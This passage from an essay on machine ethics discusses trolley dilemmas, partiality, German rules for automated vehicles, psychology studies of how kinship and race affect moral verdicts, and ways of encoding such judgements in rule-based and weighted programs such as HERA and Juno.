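A further problem is that a weighted lottery also gives the newcomer's life some influence. If the captain draws one of the three people at random and goes to that person's rock, the second rock has a two-in-three chance of being chosen because it holds two people, but the boat may still go to the first. So the complaint counts against Taurek's coin toss, but it doesn't by itself show that the captain must always save the larger group.

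### The drowning wife

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had a different worry, about what goes on in the rescuer's mind. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed an example from the American lawyer Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to insist that the man toss a coin, but still looked for a reason why fairness allowed the man to save her. He suggested that the accident had already distributed the danger by chance.

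Williams thought Fried should not have needed such a reason. If the husband thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has "one thought too many". She might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams believed that attachments like this give people a reason to go on living, so it is too demanding to let people act on them only when impartial morality permits it.

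A utilitarian can agree about what the husband should think, because people need not use the utilitarian principle to make their decisions. People who love their families without calculating may well do more good than those who calculate. Railton developed this reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a consequentialist who does not always think about the general good when he does something for his wife, but who would change his way of life if he came to believe that it did more harm than good.

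This is a good answer to the complaint about the husband's thoughts during the rescue. But his devotion still ultimately depends on the general good, and Williams could object to that as well. Williams would also think the reply gives the wrong verdict if the husband must choose between his wife and five strangers. A utilitarian may excuse him for saving her, and may even be glad he is the kind of person who would, but will normally say he did the wrong thing. Godwin was equally strict about the related bias of overrating our friends because we know their virtues better than those of strangers. He thought this might excuse an error but "can never change error into truth".

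### Turning the positions into formulas

On the counting view, every person has a weight of 1, so the value of saving a group is the number of people in it. To represent Godwin's view, a programmer would replace the 1 with each person's worth to humanity. These weights can vary between people but do not depend on who the rescuer is.

Agent-relative weights can represent the view that people are not interchangeable units. Let w(a, i) be the weight that agent a should give to person i. For a mother, w might be 6 for her child and 1 for anybody else. If her child is on one track and five strangers are on the other, saving the child scores 6 and saving the strangers scores 5. For a passer-by with no ties to any of them, the scores are 1 and 5. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because the program takes the agent's identity as an input.

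These weights make it the mother's duty to save her child, which suits a special obligation. A permission to save a friend needs a different formula. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that agents may give their own interests extra weight, up to a limit, without having to. We can adapt his idea by letting the friend's weight m be any number from 1 to k:

Saving a group is permissible if and only if its total is at least as high as the alternative's for at least one value of m from 1 to k.

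Suppose k is 6. When the owner chooses between David and five strangers, she may save David, because his weight can be 6, or the five, because it can also be 1. If there were seven strangers, she would have to save them. The limit reflects Parfit's claim that we may put ourselves first only up to a point. Someone may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, but he should not let the stranger die to keep his umbrella.

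The program can apply the argument from ties without weights. It compares the strongest individual claim on each side. If one is stronger, the agent should help the person who has it. If they are equal, the program crosses both off and repeats the comparison with the claims that remain. When everyone faces death, this gives the same verdict as counting, because the larger group still has someone left when everyone in the smaller group has been crossed off.

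The results differ when the harms are unequal. Suppose a headache is a hundred-thousandth as bad as a death. A utilitarian sum makes a million headaches as bad as ten deaths, whereas pairwise comparison always gives priority to preventing a single death. Many people would prefer the second answer, but Parfit gives a case in which pairwise comparison seems wrong. One person with arthritis is about to go blind, and many blind people are about to develop arthritis. If blindness is the greater harm, pairwise comparison favours the one person however many others there are, even though anyone who isn't helped would end up with both conditions.

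| Position | How the program decides | If David is a stranger | If David is a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Adds 1 for each person | Save the five | Save the five |
| Godwin's weights | Adds each person's worth to humanity | Depends on their worth | The same answer |
| Agent-relative permission, k = 6 | Adds weights, with a friend counting for 1 to 6 | Save the five | Save either |
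| Pairwise comparison | Matches equal claims and sees who is left | Save the five | Save the five |
| Taurek's view | Chooses at random between strangers | Even chances | The owner may save David |
| Weighted lottery | Gives each person one ticket | Five-in-six chance for the five | The same chances |

All of these are still calculations, although only the first three add up lives. The lotteries just need a source of random numbers. But a binary rule usually judges the act, and a lottery doesn't fit that form. For someone who believes a lottery is required, the same rescue may be right if the agent tossed a coin and wrong if she didn't, so the rule has to judge how she chose. Taurek himself said he would toss a coin and that this best expressed equal concern, but he didn't call it a duty.

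Williams would say that every row leaves out the husband's direct concern for his wife. A programmer could raise her weight until the program always selected her. The output would match what a loving husband does, but their marriage would matter only because it raised her score. No weight can fix this, because Williams objects to consulting the formula at all. His objection is serious for a husband who checks the program before he jumps in, but much weaker against a program that merely classifies rescues as permissible or impermissible.

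### What German law allows

Fried accepted that a rescuer in an official position might have to ignore personal ties. A machine has no such ties, and a government that approves its rules is in a position closer to that of an official than that of a husband who could save his wife. German courts and legislators have had to decide what such rules may take into account.

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court declared this provision void. It held that the constitution did not give the federal legislature the power to authorise such a use of the military. It also held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violated their right to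 life in combination with the guarantee of human dignity. The court rejected the arguments that people accept this risk when they board a plane and that the state may kill passengers who would soon die anyway. On the second argument, it held that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains.

The court held that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate human dignity. It did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a plane with passengers despite the ruling. In 2012 the full court relaxed its earlier position and allowed the use of military weapons inside Germany in exceptional catastrophes, but it did not overturn the ruling on dignity.

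The judgment is stricter than the double effect programs described earlier. Shooting down the plane would save people on the ground even if it carried no passengers, so the passengers' deaths are not the means of rescue, and "S and not M" would permit the attack if enough people below were in danger. HERA also permitted the crew of the sinking boat to throw a man overboard because he would have drowned anyway. The court refused to apply that reasoning to the passengers.

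Cars raise a different problem, because programmers write the rules before anyone knows who will be in danger. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and states that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

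These statements are difficult to reconcile. One defence of programming a car to reduce injuries is that it lowers the risk for all road users before anyone knows who will benefit, whereas shooting down a plane sacrifices particular people already on board. But when the accident happens, the car will also hit a particular person. The commission acknowledged that it had not fully agreed on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths.

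In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a human driver in approved areas. The Act requires their accident-avoidance systems to avoid and reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight the lives further by personal features. This rules out using the Moral Machine preferences for younger or female characters, and it would also rule out Godwin's weights if worth counts as a personal feature. The number of people in a group is not a personal feature, so this clause alone does not settle whether the system may count them.

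### Public law before private ethics

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) gives a philosophical reason for leaving such decisions to the law. The argument relies on Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Because everyone is equally free, no individual has the authority to settle a dispute about rights for everyone else, and only public law that all could accept can do so. Wright concludes that a machine must put public law ahead of anyone's ethical preferences, including those of the majority.

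On the footbridge, the man has a legal right not to die for the benefit of others, while the duty to save the five is only ethical. The legal duty to respect that right takes priority, so pushing him is wrong. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper, Wright adds that nobody could rightfully force the man to jump even if he had an ethical duty to sacrifice himself.

Foot's tram driver differs because he already has a legal duty to drive safely. He would violate it if he stayed on course and killed the five, so he has legal duties to the people on both tracks. Wright thinks it rational to fall back on minimising the number of violations, but doubts whether justice allows the driver to violate one person's rights to avoid violating five people's. A legislature or court must decide. Provided that the law respects everyone's equal freedom, countries may decide differently,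 as they do about compensation for accident victims who were partly at fault.

A program based on this proposal would need a logic that can describe conflicting laws. In standard deontic logic, which formalises obligation, it is a theorem that nobody can have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it:

not (O(a) and O(not a))

Wright gives the example of a law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. If someone puts up a stop sign in front of a base, a driver has both duties, and standard deontic logic can't represent her situation without contradiction. A system of default rules could keep both laws and give one priority. Wright suggests that a logic of belief revision might be better, because it rewrites the laws so they no longer conflict and makes each change explicit.

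The proposal is least convincing about Thomson's passer-by at the switch. Wright calls this case a bad thought experiment because people's verdicts depend on how it is presented and on which cases they have read before. But the passer-by is not the driver and has no duty to drive the trolley safely. If he has a legal duty not to kill the one workman and only an ethical duty to save the five, Wright's argument about the footbridge seems to imply that he must not throw the switch, though most people endorse throwing it.

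This matters less for a self-driving car, which is in roughly the tram driver's position. The difficulty for the car is that the law may not have settled the conflict. A programmer who followed Wright's proposal would know from the German clause on personal features not to give a child more weight than an adult, but would have to look elsewhere in the law to find out whether the car may steer towards one person to spare five.

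## How identities and relationships change the verdict

In most of the trolley experiments so far, participants knew nothing about the one person on the side track. Psychologists have also made that person a cousin, a toddler, a criminal or a boyfriend, and this changes people's answers a great deal. The answers are harder to interpret, because some researchers ask what people would do and others ask what is right.

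### Relatives, partners and toddlers

Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students two kinds of dilemma and varied who would die. What mattered most was whether the possible victims were human, whether they were Nazis, and whether they were the student's relatives. The number of people and what the researchers called the social contract mattered less. The difference between acting and doing nothing, which philosophers have debated since Foot, had only a weak effect.

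O'Neill (1998), in *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, reports that Taiwanese students gave much the same answers as American students, and takes this as support for an evolved human nature. Families in both countries teach children to look after relatives, so upbringing could also explain the similarity.

The most detailed figures on relatives come from Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*. Earlier researchers had usually shown each participant several versions of a dilemma, which makes the study's purpose easy to guess. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the switch case and showed each person only one. They approached 652 people at a farmers' market in the United States and asked, "Would you flip the switch in this situation?" The versions differed in the age and sex of the person on the side track and in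 how closely that person was related to the participant.

| Person on the side track | Would flip the switch |
|---|---|
| Stranger | 77.4% |
| Cousin, great-uncle or great-aunt | 51.8% |
| Grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece, nephew or half-sibling | 47.4% |
| Parent, child or sibling | 34.3% |
| Anyone aged 2 | 34.0% |
| Anyone aged 20 | 56.2% |
| Anyone aged 45 | 58.5% |
| Anyone aged 70 | 62.0% |

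The age rows include both strangers and relatives. The odds that a participant would flip the switch were about 6.5 times as high for a stranger as for a parent, child or sibling.

A yes-or-no variable for "relative" would miss degrees of relatedness, since a cousin's life and a sister's had quite different effects. A weighted model does better here. Relatedness, age and the participant's own sex each had an effect, and the best-fitting statistical model included no interactions between them. But only about twenty people saw each version, so the study could easily have missed an interaction.

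In a second study, 956 students read a version in which everyone was about their own age. Between 73% and 80% would sacrifice a stranger, whatever the stranger's sex. When the person on the track was "your current romantic partner", the figure fell to 50% among single students, who had to imagine a partner, and to 25% among those who had one.

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues explain these results by inclusive fitness, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's idea that natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal's genes survive, including the copies its relatives carry. On this account, people protect those who share their genes, have their reproductive lives ahead of them or might have children with them. The gap between real and imagined partners fits at least as well with the idea that people protect those they love. Participants often wanted to tell the researchers about the real person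 they had pictured. Genes, love and duty usually go together in families, and none of the 32 versions included an adopted daughter, a case that would help to separate their effects. The researchers planned to measure emotional closeness in later work.

How much a relationship matters can also depend on what is at stake. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes research in which people were more inclined to help poor relatives than rich ones with everyday problems. In life-or-death situations, this preference reversed for distant relatives and disappeared for close ones.

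Dislike has a less predictable effect. *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* reports an experiment in which participants rated their willingness to harm people including a relative, a stranger, somebody they disliked and a criminal. In both the switch and footbridge cases, the victim's identity accounted for about 47% of the variation in the ratings, after the researchers set aside general differences between participants. People were least willing to harm a relative. On the footbridge, they were more willing to harm someone they disliked than a stranger, but at the switch they were more willing to harm the stranger. A model with one fixed weight for dislike could not reproduce both results.

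### Chip, Tyrone and the homeless man

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) looked for an influence on moral judgement that people would not want to admit to, unlike a preference for sparing their own sister. They first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should influence a judgement about harming some people for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race and nationality were irrelevant, and 80% said the same of sex. They were divided on health, which 49% called relevant, and on the victim's closeness to the person judging, which 54% called relevant. Age was relevant to 62%.

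The researchers then gave 88 students a footbridge case in which the agent throws a large man in front of a trolley to save a hundred people. For half the students, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and moral, and whether they agreed with general statements, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let a few innocent people die for a greater good.

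Politically liberal students supported the sacrifice less when the victim was named Tyrone. The regression coefficient was −0.40 for them and 0.01 for more conservative students, where 0 would mean the name made no difference. A second experiment, with 176 people and an overcrowded lifeboat scenario, varied only the victim's name, and the pattern was the same but weaker (−0.19 and 0.05). Of the participants who were asked, 92% said a victim of another race would not have changed their answers.

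In a third experiment, 38 students judged both trolley versions in turn. The liberals again supported the sacrifice less if they read about Tyrone first, but they then judged Chip's case the same way. Across all participants, the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, and every participant wrote that race should play no part in such a decision. The liberals' consistency counts against a possibility Uhlmann and colleagues had raised, that they were particularists of a kind, content to use different principles for different victims. They seem to have judged the first case partly by the man's name, and then applied that judgement to the second as a matter of principle.

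Conservatives judged inconsistently when the subject was war. In a study of 144 students, they were more willing to accept unintended civilian deaths in a military attack when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

These samples are small and some of the results only just reach statistical significance, so the size of the effects is uncertain. They still raise a practical problem for anyone who wants to learn weights from verdicts, because the resulting moral code would depend on how the survey was laid out. The data may contain a weight for race if each participant sees one version, but that weight nearly disappears if the same people see both.

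Other experiments found that people distinguish between social groups. In *On the wrong side of the trolley track*, Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues (2010) asked how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person for five, varying who the people were, and used brain scans to study how people value different lives. Participants found it most acceptable to save members of their own group, such as Americans. According to *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, participants found it most acceptable to sacrifice homeless people and least acceptable to save them. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* reports that Spanish participants approved more of giving up one's own life to save Spaniards than to save Americans.

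### What people would do and what they call right

The strongest evidence about family comes from a question about behaviour. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues found that 66% of people said they would not flip the switch if a parent, child or sibling were on the side track. Some of them might not think flipping it is wrong. A woman might predict that she could never kill her brother, yet believe that she ought to and not blame another woman who killed hers.

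Uhlmann and Cikara asked whether an action was justified or acceptable, so their results concern moral verdicts. Participants did not have to push anyone themselves, which makes the effects of names and social groups harder to excuse as weakness under pressure.

Small changes in wording can also affect answers to the same kind of question. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the same outcomes to some participants as killing and to others as saving, and the difference strongly influenced their choices. At one market, 34% of people said yes to one wording of the question, but a different wording of the same dilemma about relatives might have produced a different figure.

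A machine that learns from human text could pick up either kind of answer, or both. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this by asking language models three questions about each situation. Its cases are about reporting wrongdoing, not trolleys. Somebody witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a member of the family. The offences run from shoving someone in a hallway to beating a person until they need hospital care, and from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason:

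1. Is it right to report it?
2. Do people report it?
3. Do you report it?

The researchers combined three kinds of crime, four levels of severity and four levels of closeness with different wordings to make 432 prompts for each question. They gave the prompts to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Closeness had very little effect on what the models called right. Every model typically endorsed reporting more than 90% of the time. When the models predicted what people would do, they expected a report about 50% of the time on average, and less often for closer relationships. Their own decisions followed their judgements of what was right, and they chose to report more than 90% of the time on average. For example, o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend's burglary because personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility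 to act, but it predicted that people would keep quiet out of loyalty.

The researchers see a risk here, because advice from such a model may seem detached from how people live, and some cultures give family duties more weight than the models do. But a model would be little better if it protected a guilty friend because it predicted that most people do. The gap between the second and third answers is a fault only if loyalty is a good reason for silence, which the experiment doesn't test.

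The paper also provides little evidence that the models' predictions are accurate. Four annotators assessed 80 of the cases, and the models' answers were fairly close to theirs, with an average error of about 25 percentage points. But the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report it. The comparison therefore mixes two questions that the rest of the study treats separately. The paper acknowledges that it cannot establish how well the predictions match real behaviour.

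A model might treat trolley cases differently, because reporting a brother for assault doesn't kill him. The question of whether to report a serious crime also has a fairly clear conventional answer, as the researchers point out, whereas people disagree about whether a mother may sacrifice her son for five strangers.

### Five facts about one person

Suppose a programmer wants a rule that takes some of this into account. She starts with "divert if more people are saved" and assumes a switch case in which five people are on the main track and one is on the side track. She then adds five yes-or-no facts about the one person:

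- K: the person is the agent's child.
- P: the agent promised to protect the person.
- C: the person consented to the trolley being diverted.
- D: the person caused the danger.
- T: the person is trespassing on the track.

Five yes-or-no facts give 2⁵ = 32 situations and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible tables of verdicts. A programmer who didn't know how the facts affect the verdict would have to consider all 32 situations separately, including the one in which the person who would die is the agent's child, was promised her protection, is trespassing, caused the danger and then consented to die.

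She can do much better if most facts work the same way across situations. The five default rules below are in order of priority, and the agent obeys the first that applies.

| Line | Default rule | Situations it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the person consented, diverting is permissible. | 16 |
| 2 | If the person is the agent's child, it is impermissible. | 8 |
| 3 | If the person caused the danger, it is permissible. | 4 |
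| 4 | If the agent promised to protect the person, it is impermissible. | 2 |
| 5 | Otherwise it is permissible, because more people are saved. | 2 |

These five lines settle all 32 situations, 22 as permissible and 10 as impermissible. Trespassing appears nowhere in the list, so the situations fall into 16 pairs that differ only in whether the person is trespassing and always have the same verdict. As a single formula, the list reads:

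S and (C or (not K and (D or not P)))

where S again means "fewer people die if the agent acts".

The verdicts are assumptions made for this example, and each is open to dispute. The answers from the farmers' market give line 2 some support, although they concern what people would do. Line 3 assumes that people object less to sacrificing someone who is to blame. *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (Conway, 2024) compares guilty and innocent victims, and also considers the opposite possibility, that people may feel threatened by an innocent victim they cannot help and so come to value him less.

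Such a short list was not guaranteed to exist. If each line may mention at most one fact, there are eleven possible conditions (each fact true, each fact false, or no condition at all) and two verdicts, so there are 22 possible lines. That allows at most 22⁵, or about 5.2 million, lists of five lines, and many of those produce the same table. So fewer than one table in 800 has a list like this. The programmer is assuming that morality is one of those tables, which seems reasonable for consent and promises, since people use both precisely because they have much the same effect in many different situations.

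The order of the lines matters when two of them apply and give different verdicts. Suppose the agent's son tied the five people to the track. Line 2 forbids her to divert the trolley onto him, and it takes precedence over line 3, which permits it. Swapping these two lines would allow her to divert it and would change four of the 32 verdicts. Swapping lines 1 and 2 instead would change eight, because the agent could no longer divert the trolley onto a child who has consented. The 24 possible orders of the first four lines produce 14 different tables. People who agree on every line could therefore still disagree about many cases if they rank the lines differently.

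A new fact can also make the list fail. Suppose another of the agent's children is among the five. Line 2 still forbids her to divert the trolley, so she must let one of her children and four other people die to spare her other child. Almost nobody would accept this, even among people who thought line 2 was obviously right. A parent's special obligation to her child justified line 2, and the agent now has that obligation to a child on each track.

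She can repair the list with one more default that sets line 2 aside when the agent has a child on each track. The table behind the list grows to 64 situations, with about 18 quintillion possible sets of verdicts, but she doesn't have to write any of them out, which is how default rules are supposed to work.

The new case also shows that all five facts are about the person on the side track, which is a larger problem. Any of the other five people might also be the agent's child, have consented or have caused the danger. Five facts about each of six people require 30 binary variables, which give more than a billion (2³⁰) possible situations. Some of these need comparisons that can't be made with the list, such as one child against two, or a promise to one person against promises to three. The programmer could add a line for each combination, but it would be simpler to count or weigh the claims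 on each side, as in several positions in the previous section.

### Settings that change with the context

A programmer who prefers weights can make them depend on the facts. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to do this and its implementation in Juno, the program based on HERA. Each change in the machine's ethical settings has a guard, a logical formula that must be true for the change to take effect and remain in effect.

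Their simplest example is a smart home program that controls a light. Having the light off scores 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility scores −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching the light off would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the program leaves it on. At night, it would score 1 + 0 = 1, so the program switches it off. The program also switches the light off during the day, because people can see without it.

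Juno repeatedly observes its surroundings, draws conclusions and works out which guards are true. Each time, it resets the values to their defaults and applies every change whose guard is true, so changes made for one context do not persist after it ends. HERA then uses the new values to judge which of the available actions are permissible, and Juno carries out one of them.

The guards can change more than utilities. In another example, the house can turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. One version of the program applies a principle from Kant. As formalised in HERA, the principle allows an action to use somebody as a means only if one of the action's goals also benefits that person. The program therefore turns the console on when a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children will benefit from the presents, but not when the parent wants to watch television.

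The method can be applied to the switch case. By default, the workman's life has a utility of 1. A guard for "the one is the agent's child" raises it to 6, which, as in the section on counting lives, means the agent must not throw the switch. Another guard, for "the one has consented", sets the utility back to 1. If the agent's child has consented, both guards are true and assign different utilities to the same life.

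Dennis and colleagues avoid this situation by requiring consistency. If two guards can be true together, they may not set the same item to different values. The program can then apply the changes in any order, but the programmer has to prevent conflicts in advance. Here she could rewrite the first guard as "the one is the agent's child and has not consented". If she did this for the whole list of default rules, the guard for the promise would have to say that the person had not consented, was not the agent's child and had not caused the danger. She would no longer need a separate ranking, because she would have written it into every guard. Dennis and colleagues leave open how a machine should resolve conflicts between contexts that do overlap.

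They gain the ability to check the result. A model checker is a program that goes through every possible course of events in a description of a system, looking for one that violates a stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues used one to prove that their smart home always evacuates the residents if it believes there is a fire, whatever other contexts apply. If the requirement had failed, the checker would have returned an example of the failure. A programmer could similarly check that no combination of the five facts leads the agent to divert a trolley onto her child without the child's consent.

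She can't use the checker to decide whether a guard belongs in the program. Dennis and colleagues warn that their technique could just as well encode unethical behaviour that depends on context. A guard that halved the utility of a homeless person's life would be consistent, run without errors and match the preferences that Cikara and colleagues found.

### Which differences matter morally

Race is the easiest case. A person's race makes no difference to what he loses by dying, what he has done, or what anybody owes him, so an effect of race on the verdict is a bias. Participants mostly agreed, but it would still be a bias if 87% of the students had called race relevant, because that would only show what the students believed. The same is true of homelessness and of whether a victim is Iraqi or American, at least when the agent has no special duty to one side.

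Consent, promises and responsibility for the danger are different, because they depend on what somebody has agreed to, promised or done. Hardly any moral theory treats all three as irrelevant, though a utilitarian would count them only for their effects on well-being. The case for counting trespassing is much weaker. Someone who crosses a railway line where he shouldn't has broken a rule, but it's hard to see how this makes his death matter less.

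Whether kinship justifies a preference depends on who is acting, and love for a romantic partner is similar. The arguments for partiality at most permit or require the mother herself to favour her child. They give a signalman, a car manufacturer or a machine that serves the public no reason to do so. A weight learned from the farmers' market participants would therefore not belong in a public machine, even if every participant had been justified in refusing to flip the switch.

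Whether age should count is still disputed. A two-year-old stands to lose more years than a seventy-year-old, which is at least the right kind of reason to favour the child, and most of the students surveyed by Uhlmann and colleagues thought age should count. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat the young and the old equally, and the German rules prohibit distinguishing by age. These positions are compatible if age is relevant to a private rescuer but too dangerous a criterion for the state to use.

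The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* reports that philosophers disagree about how far experiments can settle such questions. Some derive moral principles without appealing to facts about human psychology, while others think ethics has to start from what human beings are like. Kumar and Campbell, quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 06*, take the moderate view that experiments can reveal that whatever causes people to judge two cases differently does not justify the difference. This is useful because someone who had read only the answers about Tyrone would not have known that the name played a part.

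An experiment can reveal a bias only with the help of a moral premise. In the names experiment, changing the name changed the verdict, and we call this a bias because we already believe that race is irrelevant. In the experiment on relatives, replacing a stranger with a sister changed the answer just as clearly. Someone who thinks, like Godwin, that being related to a person is no reason to save them first will call that a bias too.

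## What is lost between the scene and the yes-or-no answer

Before she wrote her first rule, the programmer who listed five facts about the person on the side track had already decided to make "the agent diverts the trolley" the act, treat the death as one of its effects, and leave out the weather, the railway's safety record and whatever the agent was thinking. The rule then returns only "permissible" or "impermissible", which doesn't show whether the choice was close or whether the agent owes the dead person's family anything.

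### What counts as the act

In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney (2019) apply HERA to a trolley case with one person on each track. One of HERA's principles, which they call deontological, permits any act that is not bad in itself. If pulling the lever is a neutral act and the death is its consequence, this principle permits pulling. Many textbooks say that deontology forbids it, and a programmer can get that verdict by giving the pulling itself a negative utility. Lindner and Möllney think she may do so if she believes that pulling the lever and killing the person are the same act. Her redescription of the act then changes the verdict under the same principle.

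Ordinary observers have a similar choice, since they can say that the passer-by pulled a lever, turned a trolley or killed a man. According to Mikhail, the mind arranges these descriptions in an act tree and then judges the act. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest that moral judgement also influences how people arrange the descriptions.

### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2010), in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, describes a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants the profit. The company starts the programme, and it does harm the environment. Most participants say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But if the programme helps the environment and he cares just as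 little about that, most say he helped it unintentionally.

Knobe's results for the phrases "in order to" and "by" bear more directly on trolley rules, because they show where people place an event in the tree. People say that the chairman started the programme in order to increase profits, but not that he increased profits in order to start the programme. They also say that he harmed the environment in order to increase profits, and that he increased profits by harming the environment. They reject the equivalent sentences about helping the environment. Knobe suggests that when people judge the harm to be wrong, they merge it with the act below it in the tree, so an event that would otherwise be a side effect becomes part of the route to the goal. In *Action trees and moral judgment*, he reports experiments on this and rejects the simpler view that people first build the tree and only then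 use it to judge.

The distinction between killing and letting die seems to be affected too. In another experiment, a doctor disconnects an unconscious, dying man from a respirator. When the doctor thinks the man deserves to die with dignity, participants tend to say that he allowed the man's life to end. When he thinks the man is a "bum" who is wasting his time, they tend to say that he ended it. In both versions he does the same thing and hopes the man will die.

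### A rule that needs its own answer

The double effect principle takes as input whether a harm is a means to an end. If people's verdicts influence whether they see the harm as a means, this input depends partly on the verdict the principle is meant to produce.

An exaggerated version makes the problem clear. Let W be "the act is wrong" and M, as before, "a death is the means of rescue". Suppose that only M matters for the verdict, and that people see a death as a means exactly when they already think the act is wrong:

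W := M

M := W

These equations have two solutions, one with both variables true and one with both false. Someone who already opposes turning the trolley will say that the passer-by saves the five by killing the one, and conclude that he acts wrongly. Someone who already favours turning it will call the same death a side effect and conclude that he may do it. Both apply the rule correctly. HERA doesn't allow such equations, because no consequence may depend on itself, so the programmer has to enter one of the values herself. If she sets M according to how the case strikes her, she may be entering her own verdict.

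The experiments don't show that people's reasoning is this circular. They concern an indifferent chairman, not someone trying to save lives, and they show only that moral judgement influences people's descriptions, not that it determines them. The wording of the question also matters. When researchers asked whether the chairman "intended" the effect, participants on the whole did not agree in either story, though they were more inclined to agree about the harm. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on a principle about intended harm, but moral judgement still had some influence on the answers.

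*The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, by Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), gives another reason for caution. Its experiments with four- and five-year-olds indicate that the effect is not specific to moral status. If breaking any norm can produce the effect, an observer might only need to notice that the agent ignored a norm, and could do that before deciding whether the act was wrong overall. The description would still depend on norms, but not necessarily on the verdict the rule is supposed to produce.

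Cushman and Young argue that influence can also run the other way, from ideas about causes and intentions to moral judgement. The two claims are compatible. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes both how an agent's mental states affect moral judgements and how people may reason backwards from an outcome to what the agent had in mind.

Knobe argues that people don't call the harm intentional simply to justify blaming the chairman. He cites a study of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion. These patients normally show little emotional response, but they gave the usual answers about the chairman, and all of them called the harm intentional. This is evidence against an explanation based on a flash of anger, though a person could want to assign blame without feeling angry.

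### Describing every scene in the same way

A program can avoid the circle by using a fixed procedure to describe each scene before it applies any moral rule. Berreby and colleagues' program and the counterfactual test in Saptawijaya and Pereira's book both do this, since neither depends on whether the act seems wrong.

Intentions are harder, because when an act has both a good and a bad effect, we can't tell from the act alone which one the agent wanted. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent*, propose that people start by presuming good intentions, as in Mikhail's account, and a program could do the same by default. The program would still need to classify deaths as bad and rescues as good, but hardly anyone disputes that, and it doesn't settle whether the act is wrong.

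I think this reply answers the charge of circularity, but it does less to show that the resulting description is correct. HERA's but-for test and Mikhail's analysis are both fixed procedures, yet they can give different answers about whether the shove uses a harm as a means. If a programmer chooses between them by checking which one forbids the shove, her verdict is again determining the description.

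She could choose the procedure that best matches how people represent actions. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, argue that researchers can use act trees to test claims about these representations and can settle disputes with new experiments. Such experiments would help a programmer who wants to reproduce people's descriptions. But if an experiment relies on phrases such as "by" and "in order to", the answers may include the moral influence that Knobe found. She would then have to decide whether to reproduce that influence or remove it.

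### How difficult the choice was

People also make several kinds of moral judgement that a single verdict can't distinguish. According to Kupfer et al., people give different weights to what the agent was thinking and what happened depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. In experiments that Fiery Cushman published in 2008, participants judged an act wrong mainly if the agent wanted to cause harm and believed that it would occur, whether or not it did. A verdict of "impermissible" therefore doesn't settle how much to blame the agent or whether to punish him.

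The verdict also does not show how difficult the choice was. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) tried to predict difficulty from HERA's equations. HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts on the switch case but the same verdict on the overloaded boat, where the heaviest man dies whatever the crew does. The researchers therefore expected people to find the boat case easier.

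The study also used a case in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. It has the same structure as the switch case, but with three people on one side instead of five. Sixty online participants saw the cases in pairs and judged which decision in each pair was harder, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Harder decision, by number of participants |
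|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | Pregnancy 30, switch 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | Pregnancy 38, boat 22 |
| Switch and boat | Switch 44, boat 16 |

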